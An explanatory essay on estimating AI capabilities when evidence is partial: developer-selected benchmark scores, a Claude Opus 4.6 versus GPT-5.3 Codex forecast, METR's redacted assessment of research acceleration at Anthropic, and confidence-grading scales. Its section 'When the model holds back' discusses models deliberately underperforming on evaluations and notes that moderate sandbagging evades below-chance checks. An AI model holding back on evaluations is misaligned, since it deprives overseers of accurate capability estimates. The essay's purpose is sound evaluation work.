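When a company releases a new model, it produces most of the first scores and decides which to publish. Outsiders all start from those published scores when they estimate the model's other capabilities. If the company left out its weaker results, their estimates will all tend to be too high, and recruiting more outsiders won't correct this because none of them has the missing scores.

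Suppose, for illustration, that each benchmark places a model on the ECI scale with a typical error of 4 points, and that the errors are unrelated. The developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the five that place the model highest. On average, those five will put the model about 3 points too high. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points double the 80% horizon, so the predicted horizon will be about 50% too long.

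The five best results will also agree more closely than five random ones, with a typical spread of about 2.5 points instead of 4. An evaluator who mistook them for a random sample would calculate a standard error of about 1.1 points for their average, much less than the actual error of 3. Selection can shrink the spread among estimates, whereas other kinds of shared error leave it unchanged.

The error from selective reporting is smaller if developers chose the scores of earlier models in the same way, because a regression line fitted to inflated scores already accounts for some of the inflation. It is larger if independent evaluators produced the older scores and the developer produced the new ones. The direction of the error can also change, because high scores attract customers, but a developer who wants to show that a model can't help build a weapon would rather publish low ones.

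### Two models with one benchmark in common

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex almost immediately afterwards. A forecaster tried to estimate the models' time horizons without waiting for METR's figures. In a poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers, the average guesses were 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

The forecaster then used the regression method, with some changes. Some recent models had results only on newer tests, so the forecaster added four of these to the ECI and refitted it, using ten benchmarks of hard reasoning or multi-step work. The forecaster fitted the regression line to eight models released in 2025, giving the strongest up to twice the weight of the weakest because new models probably resemble recent ones more. The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well.

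But the available scores for the two new models hardly overlapped:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 63% | 65% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | yes | no |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | yes | no |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | yes | no |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software problems) | no | yes |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | no | yes |

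On the one benchmark they shared, Codex was two points ahead. If that benchmark had a slope of 0.1, the lead would be worth less than one ECI point. Yet the regression put Codex about where the poll had and Opus far higher, mainly because Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, which the fit rated as the hardest of the ten benchmarks.

The forecaster didn't believe the result. Developers tend to publish the benchmarks that suit their models, and Anthropic's list included ARC-AGI-2 but not SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI released its model in response and might have picked tests on which it expected to beat Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier models had also fallen slightly short of the line's predictions, while several of OpenAI's had exceeded them. The forecaster therefore guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

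Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a fairly weak one on GDPval-AA. When the forecaster added them, the fitted difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose. This moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, though neither model had changed or received a new score. Gemini's estimate was 11 hours, again raised by ARC-AGI-2. Its predecessor had ended up 18.5% below its fitted value, and the same shortfall would reduce the 11 hours to 9.

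After correcting its fitting mistake in March, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Against that figure, the poll was about a third too low and the forecaster's guess was 27% too low, so discounting the regression's high estimate made the forecast worse. But on METR's private tasks alone, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make both guesses too high. METR's wide interval includes all of these figures, so the outcome can't show whether the discount was a mistake.

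METR traced the gap between the two horizons almost entirely to RE-Bench, whose five AI research tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Such a jump on public tasks raises the suspicion that the developer may have trained the model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems. But METR's example of those problems comes from Anthropic's own report on the model, so even a direct measurement can depend partly on the developer's word.

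### Checking for selection

The forecaster could have seen how fragile the ranking was by refitting the index without each benchmark in turn. Suppose four benchmarks individually put a model at 148, 149, 150 and 161, for an average of 152. Leaving out any of the first three gives about 153, but leaving out the fourth gives 149. By Naam's rule, the drop from 152 to 149 shortens the horizon by a third. The outlying score may still be right, since a model can be unusually good at one kind of task, but the evaluator should report both figures and name the benchmark responsible for the difference. Leaving out each model in turn is also worthwhile. Gemini's scores changed the ranking of two other models because few models had been tested on the newer benchmarks, which made the estimated difficulties of those benchmarks uncertain.

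Evaluators can also compare a developer's scores with those from independent testers. If the developer's scores for past models were typically 3 points higher on the same benchmarks, subtracting 3 points from its new scores is a reasonable start. Part of the gap may come from different test settings. OpenAI's scores for Codex used the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort, while METR had tested GPT-5.2 at "high".

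That comparison corrects for how a developer runs its tests but not for which results it publishes. To estimate the effect of that choice, evaluators need past models that outsiders later tested on a broad set of benchmarks. They can then calculate each model's capability twice, once from the results the developer published at launch and once from the full set.

A missing benchmark score is evidence about the result. Suppose a developer publishes 90% of its strong results on a well-known benchmark but only 30% of its weak ones, and strong and weak results are equally likely. If the score is missing, the chance that it was strong falls from 50% to 12.5%, because the developer withholds 10% of strong results and 70% of weak ones. If the developer instead publishes 50% of its strong results and 40% of its weak ones, the chance falls only to about 45%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how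 often the developer publishes each kind of result. A missing score is stronger evidence of a weak result when the developer reported that benchmark for its last three models than when it has never used the benchmark.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, in an ideal market, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller could prove but doesn't. All sellers except those with the worst news would then disclose what they know. This argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. But outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer ran, and a company rushing to respond to a rival's release may have skipped some. So an evaluator shouldn't treat every missing result as a bad one, but can fill a suspicious gap with a weak score, say 10 points below the prediction, and see how much the final estimate changes.

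### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Outsiders can at least check published scores, even selected ones. They had much less to check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to long extracts published by Zvi, they saw internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and in a few cases declined to provide relevant information. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

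METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own version of the ECI gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had previously published a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Zvi points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

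The 95% interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warns that the index measures work that is easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

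METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but this figure is much less certain.

#### The staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on average, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

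METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because they were informal Slack votes and people had put little effort into their answers. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers can be. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

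Even accurate answers would not mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A simple economic model treats progress as

progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

where a is the weight of labour. If AI multiplies the effective amount of labour by 12 and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 3.5 when a is 0.5 and 2.1 when a is 0.3. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be right, though nobody knows the correct value of a.

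The change between polls may be more informative than the gain reported in either one. If employees exaggerate by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out and the actual gain doubled. That would require similar people to have answered similar questions both times.

### A conclusion without its main evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the report's findings depended on it, which they did in this case. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

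Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He added that they could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR says they leave the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

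METR thought the withheld evidence was the most informative, but it says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements. The public therefore has one organisation's judgement about ambiguous evidence, which should count as one estimate.

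That estimate deserves some weight. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models. According to Zvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the conclusion is unlikely to reflect a preconception. But the data and the index came from Anthropic, and two of the company's researchers did analysis for the project and met frequently with METR's staff. McCandlish's comment that many of METR's conclusions match his own is weak confirmation, because he and METR had largely the same evidence.

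News coverage adds no further evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, shares most of its wording with the ETV Bharat and NDTV articles, so the claim in all three that Anthropic has doubled its pace counts as a single report.

#### What a shortened version can leave out

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

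The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was that the factor was below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had reason to be careful in stating whether the factor was slightly above or below 2.

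#### Separating the claims

Some redactions matter less. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and Lucas Sato confirmed that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, included a similar assurance, with exceptions marked in the text. Readers of those reports have to trust METR only about whether the missing passages were important, while readers of the November assessment have to trust it about what the evidence showed.

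Its conclusions don't all depend on that trust equally:

| Claim | What an outsider can go on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores are rising faster than before | Published index results, with factors from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| They are rising about twice as fast | The same results and METR's judgement |
| Use of AI is the main cause | METR's tentative attribution |
| No major bottleneck will stop progress within a year | METR's view, with the supporting analysis redacted |

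METR is not confident about the last claim, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Giving the whole report a single grade would make that claim look too secure or the first one too doubtful.

The second claim matters for Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company appears to have crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, so her conclusion interprets the public evidence rather than providing a second estimate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below the threshold, but the policy also counts acceleration that the company *expects*, which makes her conclusion easier to defend.

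### When the model holds back

Sometimes a model withholds evidence by refusing a task or by deliberately doing worse than it can. Evaluators can at least count refusals separately. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is 30%, but it could have answered anywhere from 30% to 70% correctly had it attempted every question. If the refused questions were like the others, it would have answered 50% correctly, but they may be different, because a model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

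The 70% ceiling assumes that the model tried to answer correctly. If it may have failed deliberately, the scores set no upper limit on its capability. Evaluators can detect deliberate failure when a model scores far below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the chance of guessing ten or fewer correctly is about one in 7,000. A model that scores ten has therefore probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. But a model that could score 80 and aims for 40 would escape this check.

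Running more tests in the same way adds little confidence to an estimate. Suppose five tests use the same version of a model and similar instructions, and all give about 40%. If the model holds back whenever it recognises a test, all five scores will be too low by a similar amount, and their agreement shows only that the model behaves consistently. Evaluators would learn more by changing whatever might be causing the model to hold back. They could use a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, disguise the test as ordinary work, or train the model briefly on correct answers to similar questions.

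If one of these changes raises the score to 65%, the evaluator should use that as the lower bound instead of 44%, the average of all six scores, because holding back can only lower a score. This assumes the model didn't cheat. But an evaluator who tries 20 setups and keeps the highest score is selecting results much as a developer might, and some of that score will be due to luck. Repeating the best setup on new questions removes most of this error.

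Extra training can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that it was holding back before. Training on only a few examples is more likely to bring out an existing skill than to create one, and an evaluator can train a weaker model on the same examples to see how much they teach. If the score stays at 40% after several serious, different attempts to raise it, 40% becomes a more believable estimate of what the model can do, though not a strict upper bound.

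## Assigning a confidence grade and checking it later

A decision-maker who reads "below 40 hours, medium confidence" needs to know what "medium confidence" means. It could describe the chance that the claim is true, the quality of the evidence for it, or how closely the experts agreed. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors have graded estimates for years, and their scales differ on this point.

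### What existing scales grade

US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) a grid with evidence on one axis and agreement on the other. Panels that write medical guidelines often use the GRADE system, whose levels appear in *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews*. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the labels that Epoch attaches to its figures for AI models, including the computing power used to train them, which companies often do not disclose. The newest scheme, which Mandl, Mandl and Häusl proposed in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* in September 2026, accompanies ratings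 of how exposed software companies are to AI.

| Scale | What the grade describes | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | The basis for a judgement | Quality and quantity of sources, the logic, the analysts' knowledge of the topic |
| IPCC | The validity of a finding | Evidence (limited, medium or robust) and agreement (low, medium or high) |
| GRADE | How close an estimated effect is likely to be to the true one | The type of study, then five reasons to lower the grade and some to raise it |
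| Epoch AI | A recorded figure, such as training compute | Which assumptions the estimate needs and how wrong they could be |
| Mandl and colleagues | One rating of a company | The weaker of evidence quality and agreement among raters |

ODNI and the IPCC both keep the chance that a claim is true separate from confidence in the evidence for it. ODNI defines seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a model probably cannot finish a 40-hour task, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because nobody has tried the model on tasks longer than 10 hours.

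Judgements of probability and confidence still constrain each other. National Intelligence University (2024) calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then to express low confidence in that claim, because an analyst with poor evidence has no grounds for being almost certain. Under a similar IPCC rule, a report should state the probability of an outcome only if confidence in it is high or very high. By that rule, METR could put a probability on the lower end of its interval for Claude Mythos Preview, but not on the upper end, where it had no data.

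IPCC authors should give no confidence level for quantities that are ambiguous or can't be measured. They should describe only the evidence and the agreement, as in "limited evidence, high agreement". That phrase would fit five analysts who agree but have all read the same three benchmark scores. A withheld model's success rate on a stated set of tasks can have a confidence grade because it is measurable in principle, but "the model's research ability" can't have one until somebody specifies the tasks.

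A weakness of the IPCC's grid is that confidence generally rises with agreement, whether or not the experts reached their views separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider independence only for evidence, which they treat as more robust when it comes from several independent lines.

GRADE puts more weight on reasons for doubt. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start with a high grade and other studies of treatments with a low one. Reviewers then lower the grade by one or two levels for each of five weaknesses, all of which have counterparts in capability estimates:

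| Weakness in medical evidence | Counterpart in a capability estimate |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the studies | The model cheated, or had seen the questions in training |
| Inconsistent results | Estimates from different evidence disagree |
| Indirect evidence | The proxy tests a different kind of task |
| Imprecision | The interval is too wide to settle the decision |
| Publication bias | The developer chose which scores to publish |

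Every proxy estimate has some degree of indirectness, the subject of Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues' *Core GRADE 5* (2025). Publication bias is nearly as common. *Core GRADE 4* advises suspecting it when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, and a developer's table of its own scores is similar to such evidence.

#### Labels with a number attached

ODNI, the IPCC and GRADE do not define how large an error each confidence level allows. Epoch AI does, by defining each label as a 90% interval:

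| Label | The true value should be within |
|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 |

The grade depends on what information is missing. If the only unknown is how efficiently a company used its chips, the estimate is Confident, because efficiency is usually between 30% and 50%. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only Likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one chip but did not report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The top of a Speculative range is almost 1,000 times the bottom, which reflects the uncertainty but makes the estimate of little use for decisions.

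Two details complicate checking these labels against later disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch adopted the 90% definition in June 2024, so it is unclear whether older labels meant the same thing. Each model also has a single label for its compute, size and training data, which describes the least certain of the three. A well-documented model size can therefore be labelled Speculative, and a check that included many such cases would make the label look too cautious.

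#### Capping confidence at the weaker part

Mandl and colleagues calculate confidence as

confidence = the lower of (evidence quality, rater agreement)

Both run from 0 to 1. Evidence quality is the average of five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, for how direct, recent, complete and independent the evidence is and how well the sources agree. Rater agreement is

1 − (total distance of the ratings from their median) / (2 × number of raters)

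In their example, the five marks average 0.8. Three raters give 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, so their agreement is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Confidence is therefore 0.8, which is high because it is at least 0.75. Confidence below 0.5 is low.

This rule prevents unanimous raters from making up for thin evidence, which matters because raters can agree simply because they share the same errors. Mandl and colleagues also do not count repeated outputs of one reasoning process as independent. But their agreement formula is lenient. Three raters who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would score 0.6 on average and would reach medium or high about 81% of the time. The rule also gives no credit for confirmation. With one rater, confidence equals evidence quality, and more raters can only lower it, however independent they are. Mandl and colleagues say that nobody has validated the scheme yet and that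 the cut-offs need testing.

### How people read grades, and whether high grades hold up

The word "likely" means 55–80% to ODNI and 66–100% to the IPCC. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report but only "unlikely" in an IPCC report. Readers who have seen neither definition have to guess, and research discussed by Dhami (2018) shows that people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty. She also reports that Canadian intelligence analysts were reluctant to give numbers, partly because others could easily use them to score the analysts' performance. That ease of scoring is a good argument for giving numbers.

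Confidence levels have caused at least as much trouble. National Intelligence University found that most US agencies used the same three levels but had different criteria for them. All stressed the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. After years of revised guidance, the levels still had not been shown to give accurate insight into uncertainty. The university's information ends in April 2019, so practice may have improved since. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports similar criticism of the IPCC, that authors applied its confidence scale inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

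Even consistent grades are of little use if high-grade estimates are no more accurate than low-grade ones. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in medicine. They graded 160 bodies of evidence with a version of GRADE and checked whether each estimate changed much as new studies arrived. Two researchers graded each case, and their grades had moderate reliability (0.56).

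In a survey, 208 specialists expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable. Between 71% and 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. The specialists expected at most a third of the lowest-grade estimates to stay stable, but 54% did, even on the strictest definition. Given one estimate that stayed stable and one that changed, using the grades to pick the stable one would succeed only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

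The shortfall among high-grade estimates could be due to chance, because there were only 17 of them. If 86% of such estimates really stay stable, 12 or fewer out of 17 would do so about 8% of the time. The poor grades may also have looked too strict because Gartlehner and colleagues started from questions on which the evidence eventually became strong, and early evidence on other questions may have been worse. Stability is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because an estimate can stay stable and wrong if every study shares the same error.

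*Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles of evidence-based medicine* compared about 200 Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical trials, with their later updates. Low-certainty evidence changed more often than high-certainty evidence, but the estimated treatment effects shifted by the same small amount on average whether the grade had risen or fallen. The grades may still be useful, because individual results varied a great deal and large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. But the study shows that a careful, widely used grading system can run for years before anyone learns how well it predicts.

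### A procedure for capability estimates

The procedure below combines these scales with the evidence on proxies and agreement. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

In this procedure, each estimate has an interval showing how large the error may be and a grade showing how much to trust that interval. A high grade means that the method's 90% intervals have contained the true value about 90% of the time on comparable models. A medium grade means that the method's record is short or comes from easier cases. A low grade means that the claim depends on something nobody has been able to test.

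1. State one claim about one version of the model, with the task, tools and success rate, and name the later measurement that will settle it.
2. Give the estimate and a 90% interval. Say whether the interval is for the capability itself or for the next measurement of it.
3. Set a starting grade from the method's record of predicting new models from older ones. About 20 successful predictions justify starting at high, a handful at medium, and none at low.
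4. Lower the grade by one level for each serious weakness, or by two for a very serious one. Common weaknesses are a target far beyond earlier models, a proxy unlike the real task, and scores that the developer selected. Count a weakness only if it could make this particular claim false.
5. List the data, people and assumptions behind every estimate, and merge estimates that share the important ones.
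6. Raise the grade by one level at most, and only if an estimate from separate evidence supports the claim and could have exposed its main weakness.
7. Write down which results would change the grade.

The figure of 20 in step 3 and the size of each adjustment are judgement calls. Unlike the rule of Mandl and colleagues, step 6 gives some credit for independent confirmation, but none when raters agree after reading the same file. Step 7 comes from ODNI, which asks analysts to name indicators that would change their judgements. ODNI also has them explain any change from an earlier judgement, and evaluators should do the same when they update a grade.

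#### A withheld model with three estimates

Suppose a company announces a model, publishes eight benchmark scores and gives nobody outside access. A policy requires extra safeguards for any model whose 50% time horizon on software tasks exceeds 40 hours. Three estimates are available:

- An analyst fits a capability index to the published scores and gets 12 hours.
- Another analyst fills in missing benchmarks from the same published scores, runs a regression and gets 14 hours.
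- A panel of engineers who have not seen the scores reads records of the model's work for a partner company and estimates 30 hours.

The two analysts' methods have been used on 20 earlier models, taken in order of release. Each method had a typical error of 0.5 in log hours, and the correlation between their errors was 0.8. Their 90% intervals contained the actual value for 18 of the 20 models. The panel's typical error was 0.7, and its errors were unrelated to the analysts'.

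With a correlation of 0.8, the analysts count as about 1.1 independent estimators. The variance of their average is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.2/2) = 0.225, while the panel's variance is 0.49. Weighting each group's estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the panel 31% of the weight.

| | Estimate | 90% interval | Chance of more than 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate estimates | 15 hours | 9 to 26 hours | 0.1% |
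| Analysts' shared errors included | 17 hours | 9 to 32 hours | 1.4% |

The central estimate barely changes, but the chance of exceeding the limit increases more than tenfold. The panel's estimate was more than twice the figure on which two methods agreed almost exactly, but the past errors would lead one to expect a gap of about that size. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates might have treated the panel as an outlier.

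The grade depends on the claim. The first claim, "more than 6 hours", starts at high because of the methods the analysts used. It falls to medium because the company may have published only its best scores, which could have made the estimates too high. It returns to high because the panel, which never saw those scores, provides separate evidence that could have exposed the problem. The panel's 90% interval is about 9 to 95 hours, all above 6.

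The claim "less than 40 hours" also starts at high. Suppose the longest horizon anyone has measured is 9 hours and the longest available task is 30 hours, so the methods' good record is weak evidence about 40 hours. This is a very serious weakness, and the grade falls two levels to low. The analysts' agreement can't raise it, because they used the same scores and both assumed that the trend continues. Neither can the panel's estimate, because its interval extends far beyond 40 hours.

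The evaluator would report the 17-hour estimate and its interval with both grades. In the note on what would change the grades, the evaluator might write that ten failures on ten 40-hour tasks would raise confidence in the upper claim to medium, while five successes would make the claim very doubtful.

### From a grade to a decision

Whether a 1.4% chance is small enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them costs 50. If p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability and the safeguards work, they are worth having when

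p × 50 > 1, or p > 2%

A 2% chance that the capability is present is enough to justify adding safeguards, so a developer has to be more than 98% sure that it is absent to leave them off. Low-grade evidence can therefore justify a precaution, but it can rarely justify ruling out the danger. Developers followed this logic in 2025 when they added safeguards because they could not rule out a weapons risk.

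This argument has a limit, because a large enough imagined harm would justify any precaution, even at a tiny probability. Precautions also do harm, such as refusing help to legitimate virologists. If that harm were 10 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 20%. Evaluators have no special authority to decide how large these harms are, so they should report the probability and leave that judgment to whoever is responsible for the decision. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors can word a finding to minimise either false alarms or missed dangers, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise.

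#### What a low grade does to a small probability

At 1.4%, the invented model is under the 2% threshold, so the calculation alone would allow its release without safeguards. But the low grade is a warning that the calculation may not apply. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the method fails for a model this strong, and that in this case the chance of a horizon above 40 hours is 20%. The total is

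0.9 × 1.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.3%

which is above the threshold. Even if the calculation had given a probability of zero, the total would have been 2%. Collecting more estimates by the same method can't lower that part. Only evidence about whether the method works for such models can, so a small test on long tasks may be worth more to the developer than ten further analyses of the published scores.

#### Several routes to the same harm

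*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes how to connect test results with risks. Irregular runs tasks at several levels of difficulty, plots the success rate at each, and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset threshold, such as 10%. It then compares the result with what an attack would require. Usually, several different combinations of capabilities would each be enough for an attack, and a model that has every capability in any one combination is a risk.

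An evaluator needs to find only one complete combination to raise the alarm, but ruling out the attack requires showing that every combination lacks at least one requirement. If the evaluator is 95% sure about each of three combinations and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all three is only 86%.

A 50% horizon is a natural summary of what a model can usually do, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%. For such a threat, the evaluator should estimate the 10% horizon, which is much longer than the 50% horizon and harder to measure.

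#### Using a safety margin

Engineers don't load a bridge to its estimated breaking point, and a developer shouldn't wait until the central estimate reaches the danger level. The margin can come from the estimate's typical error s, in log hours:

safeguards start at = danger level / e^(2.05 × s)

The 2.05 corresponds to one-sided 98% confidence. The combined estimate has an s of 0.39, so the margin is a factor of 2.2 and safeguards start at about 18 hours. The model, at 17 hours, is just below that and doesn't need them. If the evaluator responds to the low grade by raising s to 0.6, the margin becomes 3.4 and safeguards start at about 12 hours, so the model needs them. If the developer also plans to improve the model for two months after the assessment, and horizons double every four months, the starting point falls to about 8 hours.

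This way of deciding gives developers a reason to provide better evidence. A developer that withholds everything has to accept a large margin, but it can reduce s and keep more of its models below the limit by letting outsiders run long tasks.

### Checking past grades

When a measurement becomes available, the evaluator can check whether it falls inside the interval. Over many estimates, high-grade 90% intervals should contain the measured value about 90% of the time, and more reliably than low-grade ones.

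Suppose 7 out of 10 high-grade intervals contain the result. That looks bad, but if each interval really had a 90% chance, 7 or fewer hits would still occur about 7% of the time. Nor does the result clear the evaluator. Exactly 7 hits are nearly five times as likely if the intervals hold only 70% of the time. It takes more cases to tell these possibilities apart:

| Intervals checked | Suspicious result | How often it occurs if coverage is 90% | How often it occurs if coverage is 70% |
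|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 hits or fewer | 7% | 62% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 76% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer | 4% | 94% |

Even these figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If all ten models were tested on the same suite and its task lengths were wrong, the intervals could all miss for the same reason, and the ten results would provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Evaluators who publish a few estimates a year will need to pool their records with others who use the same definitions.

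#### Scoring rules

Coverage alone is easy to game. Someone who always answers "between one minute and one century" will have perfect coverage and tell nobody anything. The interval score, a standard measure in statistics, penalises both width and misses. For a 90% interval it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the result missed)

with everything in log hours here, and a lower score is better. Compare a narrow interval with a wide one:

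| Measured horizon | Score for 8–32 hours | Score for 2–128 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The narrow interval wins if it is usually right, and loses if it misses often.

For a yes-or-no claim, such as "more than 8 hours", the evaluator can use the Brier score, (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating confidence raises the expected score. Someone who believes a claim at 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they say 90%.

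Measurement error affects both checks. Suppose an interval contains a model's true horizon 90% of the time, and the later test has as much error as the original estimate. The measured value will then fall inside the interval only about three-quarters of the time. An evaluator who forgot this would wrongly conclude that the interval was too narrow, which is why step 2 includes stating what the interval is for.

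#### Results known only as lower bounds

The strongest models often get results that are only lower bounds, such as Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours". A lower bound can prove that an estimated interval was too low, but it can't prove that one was too high or confirm one that has an upper limit.

An estimator might give 90% intervals for ten models. Ordinary measurements settle five of them, with four hits and one miss. The other five models have only lower bounds. One of their intervals is entirely below the bound, so it missed, and the other four are undecided. Leaving out the undecided intervals gives four hits out of six, or 67%, which is unfair to the estimator because a lower bound can reveal a miss but can't confirm a hit. Coverage is between 40% and 80%, depending on how many of the undecided intervals are hits.

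Evaluators can avoid some of this by choosing claims that the test can settle. If a suite measures reliably up to 16 hours, it can usually settle the claim "more than 8 hours", so evaluators can compute a Brier score even when the exact horizon is unknown. But they may build an excellent record on these lower claims and learn nothing about claims like "less than 40 hours", so the record should not raise the grade of those higher claims.

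#### Changed versions and revised measurements

The model eventually tested may differ from the one in the estimate, as happened with Mythos Preview. The safest rule is to score an estimate only against results for the version it names, and to list other results separately. An evaluator who waits until after seeing the result to decide whether a version difference matters will be tempted to dismiss only the results that contradict the estimate.

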